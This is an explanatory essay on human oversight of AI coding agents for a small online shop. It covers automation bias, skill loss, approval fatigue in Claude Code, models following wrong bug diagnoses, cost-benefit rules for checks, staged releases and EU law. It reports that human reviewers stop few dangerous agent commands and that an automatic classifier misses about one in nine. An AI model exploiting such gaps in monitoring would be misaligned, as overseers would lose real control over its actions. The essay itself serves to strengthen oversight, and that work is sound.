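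Small changes in how people see a model's output can help them stay in control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Rejecting a change should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

A warning on doubtful output may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three different models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The shop could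 flag risky code in the same way, but a green light might reassure reviewers about errors that all the models miss.

### Losing the skill to judge

A reviewer also has to know enough to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about industrial plants and aircraft. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and step in when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they get less practice as the automation improves. When it does fail, the situation is likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before. One remedy Bainbridge suggested was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift.

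In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied an earlier stage of the problem, when people use AI while still learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming jobs with Trio. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

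The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also describes the gap as 17%, but it reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to it.

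How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| A few questions at first, then it wrote all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| It repeatedly fixed or checked their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
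| Code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Random assignment supports the overall gap but not the differences between rows. People took the quiz straight after the work, and it measured skills they had failed to gain rather than skills they had lost.

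*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. Participants solved them alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. Participants asked more often when help cost them less.

Neither experiment shows that programmers in general are becoming less skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to find out. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies' usage data cover many more people, but mostly record how they use skills they already have. Until better evidence exists, an easy precaution is for whoever reviews the shop's refund code to sometimes write or repair a small part of it without an agent.

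### Approving by habit

A coding agent that asks before every command resembles Karnofsky's tool, since nothing happens until a person agrees. Claude Code worked like this by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests.

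A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 1 command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. A better measure is the share of dangerous commands that people stop. Hyrax reports a test by Anthropic in which testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

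Anthropic used its data to justify making auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with automatic checks. Anthropic sells the product, so an independent test would be more convincing. The classifier also missed 116 dangerous commands, about one in nine. Still, a check that catches 5% to 17% of dangerous commands is hardly worth defending. The fall in human review at the company that doubled its output suggests that the problem isn't limited to one product.

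The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

People seem to be more careful with bigger decisions. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Some rejections will be matters of taste, but people are at least reading the plans. The shop should therefore ask its staff to approve one clear plan instead of 50 separate commands, and rely on the agent's isolated environment to limit the harm from any command that nobody reads.

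### Steering an agent isn't the same as checking it

Detailed directions can be wrong, and an agent may follow them even if it could have recognised the mistake. Someone who gives such directions may therefore feel more in control of the result than they are.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 538 faulty Python programs. Each model tried to repair every program under three conditions: with a correct diagnosis of the fault, a confident but wrong one, or none. A repair counted as successful if the program then passed all its tests.

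One of the programs identifies shapes on a grid. The function that looks for shape F should return `True` when it doesn't find one, so that the program goes on to look for shape G, but that line is missing. Given the correct diagnosis, Qwen3-Coder fixed the function and the program passed all 24 tests. When it was wrongly told that the bug was in the function for shape D, it rewrote that function and the program passed none of the tests.

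These are the numbers of programs that each model repaired:

| Model | With the correct diagnosis | With the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 (96%) | 459 (85%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 (90%) | 323 (60%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 (90%) | 353 (66%) |
| GLM-5 | 466 (87%) | 302 (56%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 (74%) | 313 (58%) |

The researchers also asked each model separately whether the wrong diagnosis pointed to the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered that it didn't, even though they often followed it when the task was to repair the code.

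The drop in scores from correct to wrong diagnoses overstates the harm of a wrong diagnosis, because a correct one also helps. It is fairer to compare wrong diagnoses with no diagnosis, but Jaiswal and colleagues report that comparison inconsistently. They claim at one point that wrong diagnoses were worse than none for the models in general, but describe their chart as showing this only for the three open models. They also used little or no extended reasoning and scored only the code, so a model got no credit for objecting to a diagnosis. They call the diagnoses human-generated, but their appendix gives prompts for generating them.

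In a further experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues took programs that a wrong diagnosis had made worse and gave the models up to five more wrong diagnoses, each with a failing test. Most of the programs stayed broken. The models then had five attempts to repair them without any diagnosis, and most still failed. A programmer with a repository could restore the earlier version in seconds, although the researchers call the damage irrecoverable.

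Newer models have the same weakness. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models good and misleading plans for four kinds of task. Good plans improved the score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task, while misleading plans lowered it in all 12. On mathematics problems, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 76.7% on its own, 83.3% with a good plan and 33.3% with a misleading one. Most of the drops were much smaller, and a few were small enough to be due to chance.

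Training can help a model resist misleading plans without necessarily making it better at telling them from good ones. After Wang and colleagues trained a small model to succeed despite misleading plans, such plans lowered its score by about 7 points, compared with 20 before. But good plans, which had raised its score by 13 points before the training, now lowered it by 3.

The shop's owner can use the models to judge a diagnosis. If customers with vouchers are paying the wrong fee, the owner should describe what happened and ask the agent for the cause before suggesting one. If the owner already has a theory, they can ask the agent to judge it in a new session before anyone requests a repair. The result still needs a test with a known answer, since the agent's agreement with the owner isn't evidence.

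### Deciding what to delegate

No shop can check everything closely, so it needs a rule for deciding which checks are worth paying for. If L is the loss from an error that gets through, a check pays when:

e × c × L > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of an agent's changes to the refund code are wrong, a review catches 60% of the wrong ones, and an error that gets through costs €10,000. Without the review, the expected loss is €500 per change. With it, the expected loss is €200. The review is therefore worth:

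5% × 60% × €10,000 = €300

The shop should do the review if it costs less than €300, including time spent on false alarms. For a product description where a mistake costs €20, the same review would be worth 60 cents, so reviewing a random sample is enough.

A second check is usually worth less than the first. In the shop's test with planted faults, the AI reviewer caught only 3 of the 16 that the person had missed. At that rate, adding it to the review of the refund code would be worth about €38 per change (5% × 40% × 3/16 × €10,000). It is probably still worth adding, since an AI review costs little.

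The same figures help the shop decide whether to delegate the job at all. It should compare the cost of the agent, the checks and the remaining errors with the cost of having a person do the work, including that person's mistakes. Delegation rarely makes sense for a job that a person can do in ten minutes but a reviewer needs half an hour to check.

The rule fails when an error could do damage that the shop can't recover from. Suppose 1 change in 1,000 contains a mistake that would close the business, at a loss of €2 million. Under the rule, a check that catches 60% of these mistakes is worth €1,200 per change. But even with the check, 0.04% of changes would still close the business. At 40 changes a month, the shop would have about a 17% chance of going out of business within a year. An average loss is a useful guide only for a business that can absorb the bad results and carry on.

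The shop also makes too few changes to confirm a rate as low as 1 in 1,000. Some losses have no obvious upper limit, such as a leak of every customer's address or an injury to someone following a procedure. In those cases any figure for L is a guess, and the answer depends on it.

For such cases, the shop should limit the damage, whatever the error rate. It can cap automatic refunds at €500 a day, so that even a completely wrong refund function costs at most €500 a day until someone looks at it. It can also keep a backup that the agent has no permission to delete. These limits must be outside the code that the agent can change, or one mistake could remove both the protection and the thing it protects. If no limit is possible and the loss would be unacceptable, the shop shouldn't delegate the decision.

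### Releasing a change in stages

A staged release limits the damage by giving a change to a few users first. Suppose a new delivery rule charges the wrong fee on 2% of orders, and the shop takes 1,000 orders a week. If the shop applies the rule to a random 5% of orders, about 50 orders will use it in the first week. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

After two weeks it is about 87%. With a full release, about 20 orders would be wrong every week.

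A wrong fee can go unnoticed, so the bookkeeper should check every fee in the first group of orders against the written rule instead of waiting for complaints. If the fees are right, the shop can expand the release to 25% of orders and then to all of them. Even a careful staged release will miss faults that appear only at the end of the year or under heavy traffic.

Before the first stage, the shop should make sure it can roll the change back. The simplest way is a switch that restores the old rule without a new release. The team should test the switch on a copy of the site, because the change may have altered the database so that the old code can't read it. The team should also agree in advance on what will trigger a rollback, such as two wrong fees in a day. Refunds and emails can't be recalled, so they also need a limit or a delay.

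Staff procedures can go through the same stages. If a model writes new instructions for handling returned parcels, one employee can follow them for a week while the others keep to the old ones. That employee might find that the new procedure has staff refund the customer before opening the parcel. The shop should keep the old instructions until the new ones have worked for a while, because people quickly forget a procedure once they stop using it.

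### An owner who can refuse

Each change and procedure needs a named owner, who can explain what it does, receives any warnings about it, and may undo it without asking permission. If a whole team owns a piece of code, everyone can assume that someone else has read it. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, John Callery-Coyne of the software company ReflexAI recommends human ownership along with strong tests and monitoring.

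The owner must also be able to use their right to refuse. Each refusal counts against an engineer who has a target for merged pull requests. A warehouse worker who doubts a generated procedure may have a supervisor who measures only speed. In both cases, the organisation has made someone responsible for the result without giving them the power to affect it.

To refuse a new version of the agent's program, the owner also needs another way to calculate refunds. If nobody at the shop remembers how to do it by hand, the owner will approve the new version however bad it looks, because customers are waiting for their money. Bainbridge's remedy applies here too. The bookkeeper could process a few refunds by hand once a month to stay in practice and check whether the shop could manage without the program.

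The shop should also look at how often reviewers reject changes. A reviewer who has approved 200 changes in a row may have seen only good ones, or may have stopped reading them. Planting a few faulty changes will show whether the reviewer is still reading.

### What large organisations are doing

In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages at its online shop, and a briefing note mentioned "gen-AI assisted changes" as a contributing factor, according to Futurism, which cites the *Financial Times*. Futurism also reports that Amazon responded by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to report AI-assisted changes and get a senior engineer to approve them.

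An Amazon spokesperson disputed part of this account, telling IT Brew that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because an engineer who follows a model's wrong instructions can cause an AI-related outage without using any generated code. But the case is poor evidence that AI-written code causes outages in large systems.

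Senior sign-off could still be useful, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. But if AI assists with most changes, the same few people have to approve nearly everything, and approval becomes a habit. The rule also depends on engineers reporting their use of AI, and they have a reason not to if it delays their work. Deciding which changes need senior sign-off by how much damage they could do would avoid both problems.

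Public bodies have started to use models to draft rules that bind people who had no part in that choice. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it, the Associated Press reported. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations.

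The council's vote gave the ordinance the same authority as any other, and its members could read the text before they voted. Reading the text is a real safeguard for a short ordinance but a weaker one for a long technical regulation, where the reader has to notice a missing exception, just as a reader of a formal specification has to notice a missing clause. US agencies normally publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it, so people who know the subject can object. If officials use the model that drafted the regulation to summarise the comments, they should also read a sample of the originals, because the model may leave out an objection that its draft did not address.

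### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these ideas law by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the doctors' 20-hour course suggests that awareness alone won't protect them from it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

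The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly when it has a listed use, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit, or running critical infrastructure, or when it serves a safety function in a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device. A coding agent that writes a delivery rule and a chatbot that recommends vinegar will normally meet neither condition. But if a company uses an agent to build an AI system that ranks job applicants, the finished system is likely to be high-risk no matter who or what wrote its code.

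None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Who is liable

A business usually can't avoid responsibility by blaming its model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the shop's refund program cheats a customer, the customer can likewise complain to the shop. The shop's contract with the company that supplied the agent largely determines whether the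 shop can recover any compensation it pays.

A new EU directive on product liability explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury or property damage without proving that the maker was careless, but they still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the delivery fees that the shop failed to charge.

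Harm from generated instructions is harder to classify. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended putting grated horseradish on the skin for pain. The printed time was two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. The court decided that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product under the older directive. A chatbot is software, so courts may have to decide whether its wrong advice is a defect in a product or only information, like the column's.
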